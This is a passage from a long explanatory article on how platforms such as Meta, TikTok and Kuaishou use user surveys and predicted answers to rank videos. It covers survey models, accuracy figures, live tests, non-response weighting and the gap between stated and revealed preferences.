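Multiplying the predictions lowers the rank of a video with one low prediction more than adding them does. Suppose both weights are 1, and the system predicts 9 minutes of watching and a 0.1 probability of satisfaction for one video, and 4 minutes and 0.5 for another. Adding gives scores of 9.1 and 4.5, which ranks the first video higher, while multiplying gives 0.9 and 2, which ranks the second higher.

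### Training on very few answers

Later designs differ mainly in how they keep a small number of survey answers from being outweighed by billions of clicks. Facebook puts a small model, which Meta calls the User True Interest Survey model, on top of its large one. The large model predicts outcomes such as likes, shares and watch time for every video. The small model takes those predictions, plus some features of the video and the viewer's behaviour, and learns which combinations go with a good survey answer.

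The survey model that Bakhshi and colleagues built has a similar design, and they give its formula. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the inputs, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b that make the observed answers most probable. A penalty on large weights discourages the model from fitting coincidences. Suppose there are only two inputs, the predicted probabilities of a like and of a skip, and training gives z = −0.5 + 4 × like − 2 × skip:

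| Video | Predicted like | Predicted skip | z | Predicted good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

Tens of thousands of survey answers can be enough to fit a formula with a few hundred weights, but not a network with many millions. However, the small model has little information beyond what it gets from the large one. If two videos have similar descriptions and the same predicted likes, skips and watch time, they get nearly the same predicted answer, even if one would leave the viewer feeling cheated. Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers shared little information with any single engagement signal, which they reasonably present as a reason to collect the answers. The finding also suggests that a model that depends mostly on predicted engagement will miss some of what makes the answers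 useful.

TikTok trains a separate, larger network for its surveys. The network Yu and colleagues describe takes in lists of numbers that represent the user, the video and its author, along with other facts about them. It has a separate output for each answer option, so it can estimate how likely a viewer is to call a video hateful separately from how likely they are to call it spam. An added component gives extra influence to the viewer's language, region and device, which the researchers found to be the three most useful inputs. TikTok also corrects for non-response by giving more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. Facebook's model corrects for non-response too, but in a different way.

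Kuaishou first tried filling in the missing answers. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues) trained a satisfaction model on the questionnaires and used it to estimate how satisfied users were with videos they hadn't rated. The recommender then trained on both these estimates and clicks. It also used the estimates to separate satisfying clicks from disappointing ones in each user's history, since many people had clicked on videos that left them dissatisfied. The danger is that the recommender learns from the satisfaction model's mistakes as if they were users' opinions.

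*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* presents Kuaishou's newer system, which drops the separate stage so that the ranking model can learn from new answers as they arrive. The system uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer in a neural network multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers. LoRA leaves that grid unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner grids. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full grid has a million numbers, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 16,000, few enough to learn from sparse data.

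The system then controls which data can change which part. If h is the ranking model's internal description of a user and a video, and c is the correction, there are two branches:

behaviour branch: h + c, with c held fixed

questionnaire branch: h + c, with h held fixed

Clicks and watch time can change only h, while questionnaire answers, which have their own branch, can change only c. Each branch still uses both h and c, so the ranking benefits from the answers, and the far more numerous clicks cannot overwrite their effect on c.

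In a further step, the system trains the main ranking model on pairs of videos, one rated "satisfied" and one rated "dissatisfied". The model learns to favour the satisfying video by a wider margin than the questionnaire branch does. Kuaishou's engineers adapted this step from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on human comparisons. In tests on recorded questionnaire answers, the new system ranked videos about 3% better than the older fill-in design. Removing the LoRA correction hurt performance more than removing any other part.

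### Adding the prediction to the ranking

TikTok adds its survey predictions to the weighted sum that it uses as a ranking score. Because it predicts each type of complaint separately, it could penalise a probably hateful video far more than a probably boring one.

Bakhshi and colleagues add to the score only when the prediction is fairly confident:

- if p is above 0.76, the video gains a fixed bonus, α
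- if p is below 0.38, the video loses β × (0.38 − p)
- if p is in between, its score stays the same

With the three videos above, A gains α, B stays as it was, and C loses 0.2β. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would get a favourable answer. For the lower threshold, they aimed for only 60% precision, so about two in five demoted videos would have pleased the viewer. The effect of these errors is limited because the penalty is close to zero near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and grows as the predicted answer becomes less favourable.

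Facebook uses its interest model in both final ranking and candidate generation, which Meta calls retrieval. In final ranking, the model's prediction is one input to the score, and Meta describes the resulting boost as modest. In retrieval, the model helps re-rank the list of interests that Facebook holds for each user, so that the system fetches more videos on the subjects people say they care about. Facebook also trains its retrieval models using the interest model's predictions as labels in place of real survey answers. A few thousand real answers a day can therefore be used to generate as many labels as the retrieval models need.

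Using the survey model in retrieval matters because final ranking can only reorder the videos that retrieval fetches. If those are all popular videos, a survey model in final ranking can only pick the most satisfying of them. Meta reports that the feed now shows more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

Kuaishou's newer system uses questionnaire answers to train its ranking model, so the model's output reflects them without a separate survey score.

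### How accurate are the predicted answers?

Meta has published the most useful figures, comparing its survey model with its older rules of thumb. Precision, the share of predicted matches that viewers agreed were matches, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Social Media Today reported a rise from 48.3% to more than 70%, but that compares the old precision with the new accuracy, which greatly overstates the improvement.

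The three measures together imply that viewers called about 39% of the surveyed videos a match. It is then possible to work out roughly what happened to every 1,000 videos:

| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as a match, and the viewer agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Marked as a match, but the viewer disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Not marked, but the viewer called it a match | 215 | 133 |
| Not marked, and the viewer agreed | 416 | 456 |

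Always predicting "no match" would be right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules were. The old rules were better than chance at finding matches, but their accuracy shows that Facebook knew little about viewers' interests from them alone. The survey model is a real improvement, but it is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it marks as matches.

Other platforms may predict survey answers less accurately than Meta's survey model does. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted and actual survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2, though it could do better in some cases. Treating Meta's predictions and answers as yes-or-no variables gives a correlation of about 0.14 for the old rules and 0.41 for the survey model. The comparison is rough because the other platform may have used finer scales.

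A correlation of 0.2 means that the predictions account for only 4% of the variation in answers. If predictions and opinions both follow a bell curve, a viewer shown two videos would give the higher rating to the one with the higher predicted answer about 56% of the time. The prediction is therefore poor evidence of one person's view of one video, but it is more useful to a recommender, which chooses from many candidates billions of times. If half of all videos would satisfy a viewer, about 64% of the top tenth by predicted answer would, which is a worthwhile gain for a feed.

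Some of the error comes from the survey answers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer at random, and a model could not predict random answers even with perfect information about everyone's opinions.

Their results show another difficulty. They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TikTok's best model scored 0.77 on the satisfaction survey and 0.81 on the suitability survey. However, these figures compare answers from different people, so a model can score well partly by learning who complains a lot. Ranking a feed requires predicting which of two videos the *same* person would prefer. Few users answer more than one survey, so the researchers tested this ability against other reactions, such as likes for the satisfaction model and reports for the suitability model.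 The scores fell to 0.72 and 0.71. Part of the drop may come from testing against reactions instead of survey answers, but we would also expect lower scores if the model had mostly learned how people differ, and less about how videos do.

Accuracy also varies by subject. Several platforms at the workshop said that the same survey model performed differently on subjects such as cats and politics, and that they might need more survey answers where it was weak. So average accuracy can look good even when predictions are poor on the subjects where mistakes matter most.

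### Predicting who comes back

Companies care about satisfaction partly because they expect satisfied people to return. Bakhshi and colleagues asked viewers directly how likely they were to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this", a question they call Retentive Relevance. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. For comparison, they collected 58,872 answers to the question about matching interests and 76,263 to a question about whether the video was worth the viewer's time.

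They then tried to predict whether each person would watch videos on the platform the next day. A model that used 28 days of past engagement, that day's activity and some facts about the person and the video was right 78% of the time. Adding the person's answer to the new question raised this to 83%. Neither of the other questions made a statistically significant difference. Among people with little history on the platform, answers to the new question raised accuracy from 73% to 76% and AUC from 0.63 to 0.70, so they improved ranking most for this group.

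This is a striking result for a single tap, but it reflects differences between people more than differences between videos. Someone who opens the app every evening will probably say that they are likely to return, whatever they have just watched. The model includes data on past use, which should remove some of that effect, but it can't account for a change of habits that the person already has in mind. To rank videos, a platform needs to know whether showing one video rather than another makes a person more likely to return, and only an experiment can show that. The ranking also uses predicted answers, which are less informative than the real ones in this analysis.

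The finding about the interest question does not contradict Meta's report that its interest model improved retention. One person's opinion of one video may be almost no help in predicting whether they will open the app tomorrow, even if a whole feed of better-matched videos brings slightly more people back.

An earlier preprint by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented the question as a measure of long-term value. The conference version claims only that the question predicts return over a short period, which is all the data support. The preprint also reported a correlation of 0.63 between the new question and "worth your time", but the 95% confidence interval it gave, 0.71 to 0.75, does not contain that value. The conference version corrects the interval to 0.61 to 0.65.

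### What happened in live tests

All four systems have done well in live tests against the ranking they replaced:

| Source | Test | Change in survey answers | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Interest model, more than 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2%, rule violations −0.34% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Retentive Relevance, 14 days | Not reported | Sessions per user +0.030%, likes +0.169%, skips −0.188%, reported content −1.36%, "not interested" −2.6% |
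| Yu and colleagues | TikTok's survey model after launch | "Inappropriate" answers −2.06% | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |
| *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* | Kuaishou, 7 days, two parts of the app | "Satisfied" +0.93% and +0.53%, "dissatisfied" −0.65% and −1.13% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46%, seven-day retention measure +0.042% and +0.043% |

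Bakhshi and colleagues label the changes they report both as per cent and as percentage points. The table uses per cent, since a count of sessions can't change by a percentage point.

In the Retentive Relevance test, sessions rose by 3 for every 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1 to nearly 6. "Not interested" taps fell by more than 80 times as much in percentage terms. The question was designed to bring people back, but its clearest effect was to remove videos they disliked. On a large platform, the rise still adds up to a lot of sessions, though no individual user would notice it.

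Meta's 5.2% rise in engagement is much larger than any gain the other companies report. Meta did not say how long the test ran or give a margin of error, and "total engagement" may combine many actions. The gain may be real, since Facebook changed retrieval as well as final ranking. It may also be larger because Meta started from weaker rules, which were very poor at identifying interests.

Part of the improvement in survey answers was to be expected. When a platform trains a model to predict answers to a question and promotes videos with good predictions, those answers should improve. This shows that the model works on new videos and new people, but not that viewers are better off in ways the question misses, so changes in other measures are more informative. In 2020, for example, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey. According to Cunningham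 and colleagues, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test, even though the survey did not ask whether the posts were true. People do often call misinformation worth their time, but evidently less often than their engagement with it had suggested.

There is less evidence on retention, and it is newer. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey models increased retention, although several platforms told them privately that some did. Tests at Meta and Kuaishou have since provided some public evidence. But Kuaishou's test lasted one week and the Retentive Relevance test lasted two, too short to show whether the effect grows or fades. TikTok has reported a 0.01% rise in long-term retention, but that was the effect of upgrading its survey model, not the effect of the model as a whole.

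Employees of the companies ran almost all of these tests, on data that outsiders cannot examine. They also had some choice about what to publish. The results table for Retentive Relevance, for example, lists only statistically significant changes. Staff at the workshop said not all of their survey models had correlated with retention, and a company has little reason to write a paper about a model that didn't.

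## Whose answers are missing, and can that be corrected?

Survey models learn from the people who answer, who may differ from everyone else. This can cause selection bias, the error that arises when the people or items that get rated differ from those that don't. It can enter at three points. People see only some of the items on a platform, mostly ones the recommender picked for them. They choose to rate only some of what they see. When a platform asks a random sample for an opinion, only some of the sample replies. Asking at random addresses the choice to rate, but the platform still lacks opinions of videos nobody saw and opinions from people who don't reply.

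Collecting more answers does not help if the same kinds of people keep giving them. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, polled 10 million people about the presidential election, received about 2.4 million replies, and predicted a decisive win for Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide. In *balance*, a guide to Meta's software for correcting biased samples, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) cite research that attributes most of the error to non-response, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply.

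### Songs people chose and songs they didn't

Measuring the bias in ordinary ratings requires ratings of random items. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, collected some from users of Yahoo! Music's LaunchCast, an online radio service. Listeners could rate each song from one to five as it played, and their ratings influenced what the station played next. In August and September 2006, the researchers asked volunteers to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. They compared these ratings with the same people's earlier ratings from normal use, focusing on 5,400 people who had already given at least ten.

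Fours and fives were many times rarer among the random songs. The setting does not seem to explain this, because in the roughly 1,700 cases where someone rated the same song both ways, the two ratings generally agreed.

The researchers used data from 400 of the participants to estimate how likely LaunchCast was to have a user's rating of a song, given what the user thought of it. They had also asked people how often they rated songs they hated, disliked, felt neutral about, liked or loved. The table roughly matches those five levels to ratings of one to five stars.

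| User's opinion of the song | Chance that LaunchCast held a rating | People who say they rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hate) | 1.4% | 78% |
| 2 (don't like) | 1.1% | 64% |
| 3 (neutral) | 2.7% | 37% |
| 4 (like) | 6.3% | 73% |
| 5 (love) | 22.5% | 94% |

LaunchCast was 16 times as likely to hold a rating of a five-star song as of a one-star song. In a survey, 65% of people said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. But the last column suggests that most of the gap arose before people decided whether to rate. They said they rated songs they hated almost as readily as songs they loved (78% versus 94%), and even if they exaggerated, that difference can't produce a sixteenfold gap. They probably didn't hear many songs they hated, because the station had adapted to their taste.

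The bias made predictions much worse. A model trained on the self-chosen ratings was wrong by an average of 1.21 stars on the random songs. When the researchers gave it the chances in the table, the error fell to 0.71. When the model had to learn those chances itself, along with everything else, its error was still below 1.21 but far above 0.71. So about 4,000 random ratings from 400 people made a much larger set of ordinary ratings far more useful.

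*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) later trained and tested several methods separately on each kind of Yahoo! rating. All of them made smaller errors on the random songs, despite having far fewer ratings to learn from. This may be partly because random songs mostly got low ratings, which are easier to guess.

The Yahoo! study selected songs at random, but its participants chose to join by clicking a link in the player, so the study could not measure how they differed from listeners who ignored the link.

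### How few people take part

User controls depend entirely on volunteers, and on most platforms only a few per cent of users do anything more than follow accounts. Twitter researchers estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Prompts can help, and Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform used them to raise participation as much as tenfold.

Low use of a control is weak evidence that people are content. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. If the two groups were otherwise similar, about a third of people would have kept whichever setting they were given, so their inaction showed little about what they wanted. The other 65% switched the counts back on, so people will use a control when they care enough and can find it.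 Teenagers may soon lose this choice, because Meta would disable like counts on their own posts under settlement terms announced in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026), subject to court approval.

Surveys reach people who would never look for a setting, but most of those people don't reply. About 2% answered on the Google system discussed below. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that POPROX, a news recommender built for research, had very low engagement with its weekly surveys even after its team tried to keep them short. The team was looking into whether it needed to offer incentives.

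### Weighting each answer

The standard correction is the one TikTok uses, which gives more weight to answers from people who seldom reply. Suppose a platform has N users. Let y be the rating a user would give if they replied, and p the probability that they reply, known as their propensity. The estimate of the average rating is:

estimate = (1/N) × the sum of y/p over everyone who replies

Inverse-propensity weighting divides each user's answer, y, by their probability of replying, p. Each user adds y/p to the total with probability p, and otherwise adds nothing. On average, a user adds p × y/p = y, which is what they would have added if everyone had replied. Over many repetitions of the survey, the estimated mean averages out to the true mean.

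Take 1,000 users, half of them fans and half casual viewers:

| | Fans | Casual viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 |
| Mean rating | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Response rate | 20% | 5% |
| Answers | 100 | 25 |
| Weight of each answer (1/p) | 5 | 20 |

raw average = (100 × 4.5 + 25 × 2.5) / 125 = 4.1

weighted average = (100 × 5 × 4.5 + 25 × 20 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 3.5

The true average is 3.5, because the two groups are the same size. If the platform doubled both response rates, the raw average would still be 4.1. The error in the raw average equals the covariance between response rates and ratings divided by the average response rate, which here is 0.075 / 0.125 = 0.6. Raising response rates therefore reduces the error only if the rate rises proportionally more in the group that responds less.

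Platforms can train a survey model in the same way, by dividing the penalty for each mistake by the probability of receiving that answer. In the example, a mistake about a casual viewer would count four times as much as the same mistake about a fan. The method also works for ratings that people volunteer, where p is the probability that a particular user rates a particular item, as *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) explains.

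Randomised tests need the correction too. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that non-response bias remains in an A/B test when the survey is optional. Suppose a new ranking leaves everyone's opinion unchanged but halves the response rate among casual viewers. The raw average rises from 4.1 to about 4.3, so the new ranking appears to have made people happier.

### What breaks the correction

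The example assumes that the platform knows everyone's response rate. In practice, it has to estimate the rates from covariates, which are facts it holds about all its users, such as age, country and past activity. Sarig and colleagues state that this requires assuming that, among people with the same covariates, the chance of replying does not depend on the answer.

Suppose the assumption fails among the casual viewers. Half of them would give four stars and half would give one, so their mean is still 2.5, but 8% of the satisfied half reply and only 2% of the disappointed half do. The platform receives 20 fours and 5 ones, with a mean of 3.4. It records that 5% of casual viewers replied, gives each answer a weight of 20, and gets an overall average of 3.95. That is better than the raw average, now 4.28, but most of the error remains. The platform could not detect this error from its data,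 because its estimate of the group's response rate is correct.

Very low response rates cause a different problem, because a few answers get very large weights. Suppose a survey goes to 10,000 users, again half fans and half casual viewers, and only 0.1% of the casual viewers reply. Those five people represent 5,000, so each of their answers has a weight of 1,000. If one of them taps five stars by mistake instead of one, the overall average rises by 0.4. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With answers from 1,000 fans and five casual viewers, the survey has an effective sample size of about 20.

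Engineers therefore often cap the largest weights, accepting some bias in return for steadier estimates. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) does something similar by pulling each estimated propensity towards a figure for the whole collection.

Estimated response rates can also be wrong. If the platform in the first example thought that 10% of casual viewers replied, when the true figure was 5%, it would give their answers half the proper weight. With the usual method of dividing by the sum of the weights, it would get 3.83, which is still closer to the truth than the raw average of 4.1. But if it thought the rate was 1%, it would get 2.83, which is further from the truth than the raw average. It is safer to overestimate a low response rate than to underestimate it.

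Propensities are even harder to estimate for recommenders that learn from clicks, because a missing click may mean that the user never saw the item or saw it and wasn't interested. A common shortcut, used in *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), is to estimate an item's propensity from its popularity and assume that it is the same for every user. This helps good videos that few people have come across, but it also helps videos that many people came across and few wanted.

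Weighting can't recover the views of a group that never replies, because there are no answers to weight. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey of North America that questions only people in the United States. The researchers probably can't make that sample represent Canada, no matter how much they know about Canadians.

### Does it work in practice?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know the missing ratings. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) filled in a complete table of film ratings and then hid about 95% of it, leaving high ratings more visible than low ones. They compared two sets of predictions, one that gave five stars to some one-star films and another that gave five stars to the same number of four-star films, a smaller error. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Measured on the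 visible ratings alone, they were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked much better. Weighting each visible rating by the inverse of its known probability of being visible recovered the true figures almost exactly. Selection bias can therefore lead a company to choose the wrong model as well as train a bad one.

They also tested the method on real ratings, with propensities they had to estimate. On the Yahoo! data, weighting cut the mean squared error on random songs from 1.891 to 0.989. For a second test, 290 online workers looked for a coat they wanted in a simulated shop, then rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 random ones. Weighting cut the error only from 1.202 to 1.093 in this test. The two tests differ in many ways, but an important difference is how the researchers estimated the propensities. They used a small sample of random ratings for the songs, and covariates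 such as age, location and the type of coat for the coats. Platforms that correct for survey non-response usually have to rely on covariates too, because they have no random sample of the opinions of people who don't reply.

In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues applied the method to a large recommender system at Google. They found that more satisfied users were more likely to respond, so the answers made users look happier than they were. For each survey, their network predicted whether the person would reply and how satisfied they would be. The predicted chance of a reply determined how much weight each answer got in training the satisfaction prediction. Since about 98% of surveys got no reply, they trained the response prediction on equal numbers of replies and non-replies, then rescaled it to match the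 real rate. They also capped the weights, so that all answers in the quarter with the lowest predicted response rates counted equally.

The new model made smaller errors about people who were unlikely to reply, and did no worse on the rest. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most in the groups with the lowest response rates and rose slightly in the group with the highest, as one would expect if the old model had been favoring frequent responders over others. But Google had assigned users to buckets at random and then sorted the buckets by response rate, so some of the difference between the groups was due to chance. The errors were also measured only on people who replied, even among those unlikely to. If satisfaction makes people more likely to reply, in ways the covariates don't capture, the measured errors could shrink while the model still overestimated how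 satisfied everyone else was.

Yu and colleagues report that, among the quarter of users least likely to submit a survey, TikTok's uncorrected model predicted only about a quarter as many complaints of sexual content as people made. Weighting for non-response raised this to just over half. In a live test, the share of survey answers reporting sexual content fell by 1.44%, or by 3.9% when TikTok weighted the answers for non-response. The larger weighted drop suggests that the users least likely to respond benefited most. However, TikTok used the same model of who responds to train the system and to adjust the result, so a mistake in that model would affect both.

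Bakhshi and colleagues used a variant called covariate balancing for Meta's survey about returning to the platform. Ordinary weighting predicts each person's probability of responding (their propensity) as accurately as possible, which should make the weighted sample resemble the whole user base. Covariate balancing chooses propensities that make the weighted sample's averages match those of the user base. Meta balanced age group, region, time on the platform and levels of activity, and trimmed extreme propensities. After weighting, respondents and the target population differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations on every covariate.

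That standard is conventional but loose for small groups. If a group makes up 30% of users, 0.1 standard deviations is 4.6 percentage points, so its weighted share could be as low as 25.4% and still pass. For a group that makes up 2% of users, 0.1 standard deviations is 1.4 points, so a weighted share of 0.6%, less than a third of the group's actual share, could also pass.

### Who is still missing

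New users are hard to correct for because the platform knows little about them. One of the most important inputs to TikTok's response model is the number of surveys a person has submitted before. A newcomer has submitted none, just like someone who has refused for years. Meta sampled less active users separately from active ones to make sure it heard from them. This works better than giving very large weights to a handful of them.

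Children under 13 who use Facebook or Instagram with a false date of birth appear in the data as older, so weighting by age counts their answers towards the wrong group. The settlement announced in Massachusetts would bar under-13s from both apps and require Meta to identify them more accurately.

People who have left can't answer a survey inside the app, and their absence can make a platform look better. If 200 of the 500 casual viewers in the first example left, the true average among the remaining users would rise from 3.5 to 3.75, although nobody had become happier. A perfectly weighted survey of current users would show that rise as an improvement. Before calculating any weights, the platform has to decide whether the survey is meant to represent departed users too.

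Language affects both who replies to a survey and what they understand. Meta had its survey questions translated into local languages and then back again to check the meaning, but before launch it tested people's understanding of the question on eight participants, all in the United States. Weighting by region does not guarantee that speakers of smaller languages are properly represented. If they skip a badly translated survey, the weighting will count people in the same region who speak the main language in their place.

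The most direct way to check all these corrections would be to persuade a random sample of people who ignored the survey to answer it, then compare their answers with the model's predictions. The Yahoo! study suggests that a few thousand answers could be useful. Platforms would probably have to pay people, and most of the sample would have to answer, or the check would have the same bias as the survey.

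## Do ratings and surveys measure what people want?

Even if everyone answered every survey, a platform would still have to decide how far to believe the answers. People often say they want one thing and choose another. Economists call what people say their stated preference and what their choices suggest their revealed preference. They have usually trusted choices more, because an answer doesn't commit the person to anything and may not predict what they do. Platforms that rank by engagement likewise treat a click as a sign that the user wanted the item.

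People don't always watch the films they plan to watch. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) cites a study of Quickflix, a postal DVD rental service whose customers watched films in a different order from the one they had queued them in. One of the paper's three authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later.

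### Two selves and a bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who took this as proof of enjoyment would refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the guest had eaten salad instead, refilling the bowl would probably be right.

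Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user views items one at a time. Each item has probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Items are worth v on average to the reflective self until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Viewing an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

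The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The user then views another p/(1 − p) items on impulse, losing W on each:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising either p or q makes sessions longer, but raising p reduces welfare. The table takes v = 3 and W = 1:

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
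| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Very hard to stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly harder still | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, so an A/B test that measured only session length would show no difference between them, although one leaves the user three times as well off. In the last row, the reflective self expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user stops opening the app. A platform that raised p in small steps would see sessions lengthen at every step until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

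Making content harder to stop watching can increase welfare if the content also becomes more valuable. For example, if v rose from 3 to 4 as p rose from 0 to 1, welfare would peak at about 11.5 when p was 0.55. Engagement can also be misleading when people make every choice deliberately, because a series of long tutorials keeps them watching longer than one short video that answers the question. Engagement is a good guide to welfare when little of the content is hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable.

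In the model, retention is a better measure of welfare than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit. The user in the table visits whether welfare is 18 or 1, and real people also open apps out of habit.

The model's conclusions about welfare depend on treating the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, which the mathematics can't justify.

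### Enrichment, temptation and the alternative

If clicks mislead, a platform could simply recommend what people rate highly. Anwar and colleagues show why this can also fail. In their model, every item has some enrichment, which is the value a person gets from it, and some temptation, which is its immediate pull. People choose whichever option has the highest score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

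When people rate an item they have finished, they use a similar formula with a higher λ, because rating involves more reflection than choosing. They also always have an outside option, such as another app, homework or sleep. Suppose λ is 0.25 for choosing and 0.75 for rating:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History documentary | 9 | 2 | 3.75 | 7.25 |
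| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | – |

A system that ranks by ratings recommends the documentary, but the user prefers to scroll through the other app instead and gets an enrichment of 1. The user gets an enrichment of 2 from a system that ranks by clicks, because it recommends the cat video. Neither system puts the science show first, although it would give the user an enrichment of 6. Recommending all three would be no better than recommending the cat video alone, because the user would choose the cat video.

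The best recommendation depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. If the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1, revision has a choice score of 3.25. All three videos score higher, so the user would choose any of them over revising. The platform would then serve the user best by recommending nothing, but few companies would want to do that. The author who returned *Lawrence of Arabia* eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

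Anwar and colleagues prove that the platform should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user goes elsewhere. To do this, the platform needs to know how enriching people's alternatives are, which the researchers suggest measuring with short surveys.

Their evidence comes from simulations. With 1,000 simulated users, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings when the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives. They also used real ratings from MovieLens but had to simulate the clicks. They tested their method on users who behaved as their model predicted, so the results can't show whether real people choose this way. The model also suits YouTube and Netflix better than X, where seeing a post is nearly the same as consuming it.

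### What Twitter users said about their feeds

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

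Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers angrier, by 0.27. Among political tweets, these differences rose to 0.75 and 0.37. Political tweets in the engagement feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and made readers feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17. The engagement feed made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted that it would increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, since Twitter wanted people to return.

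People liked the tweets in the engagement feed slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. If opinions followed a bell curve, someone comparing a random political tweet from each feed would prefer the one from the engagement feed about 45% of the time. The gap is modest, but people's behaviour went in the opposite direction. Twitter's own experiments found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

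The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten of the roughly twenty tweets. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement feed. But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

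Ranking by what people say they want may therefore show them more of their own side. Milli and colleagues contrast this with an earlier Facebook study, which defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. They suggest political loyalty may be more deliberate than racial or religious bias. They also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side, but it relied on the researchers' judgement as well as the users'.

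The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil posts from their opponents. The simulation also used participants' actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict nearly all of them, and its predictions would be much less accurate. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

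### Values and replies on X

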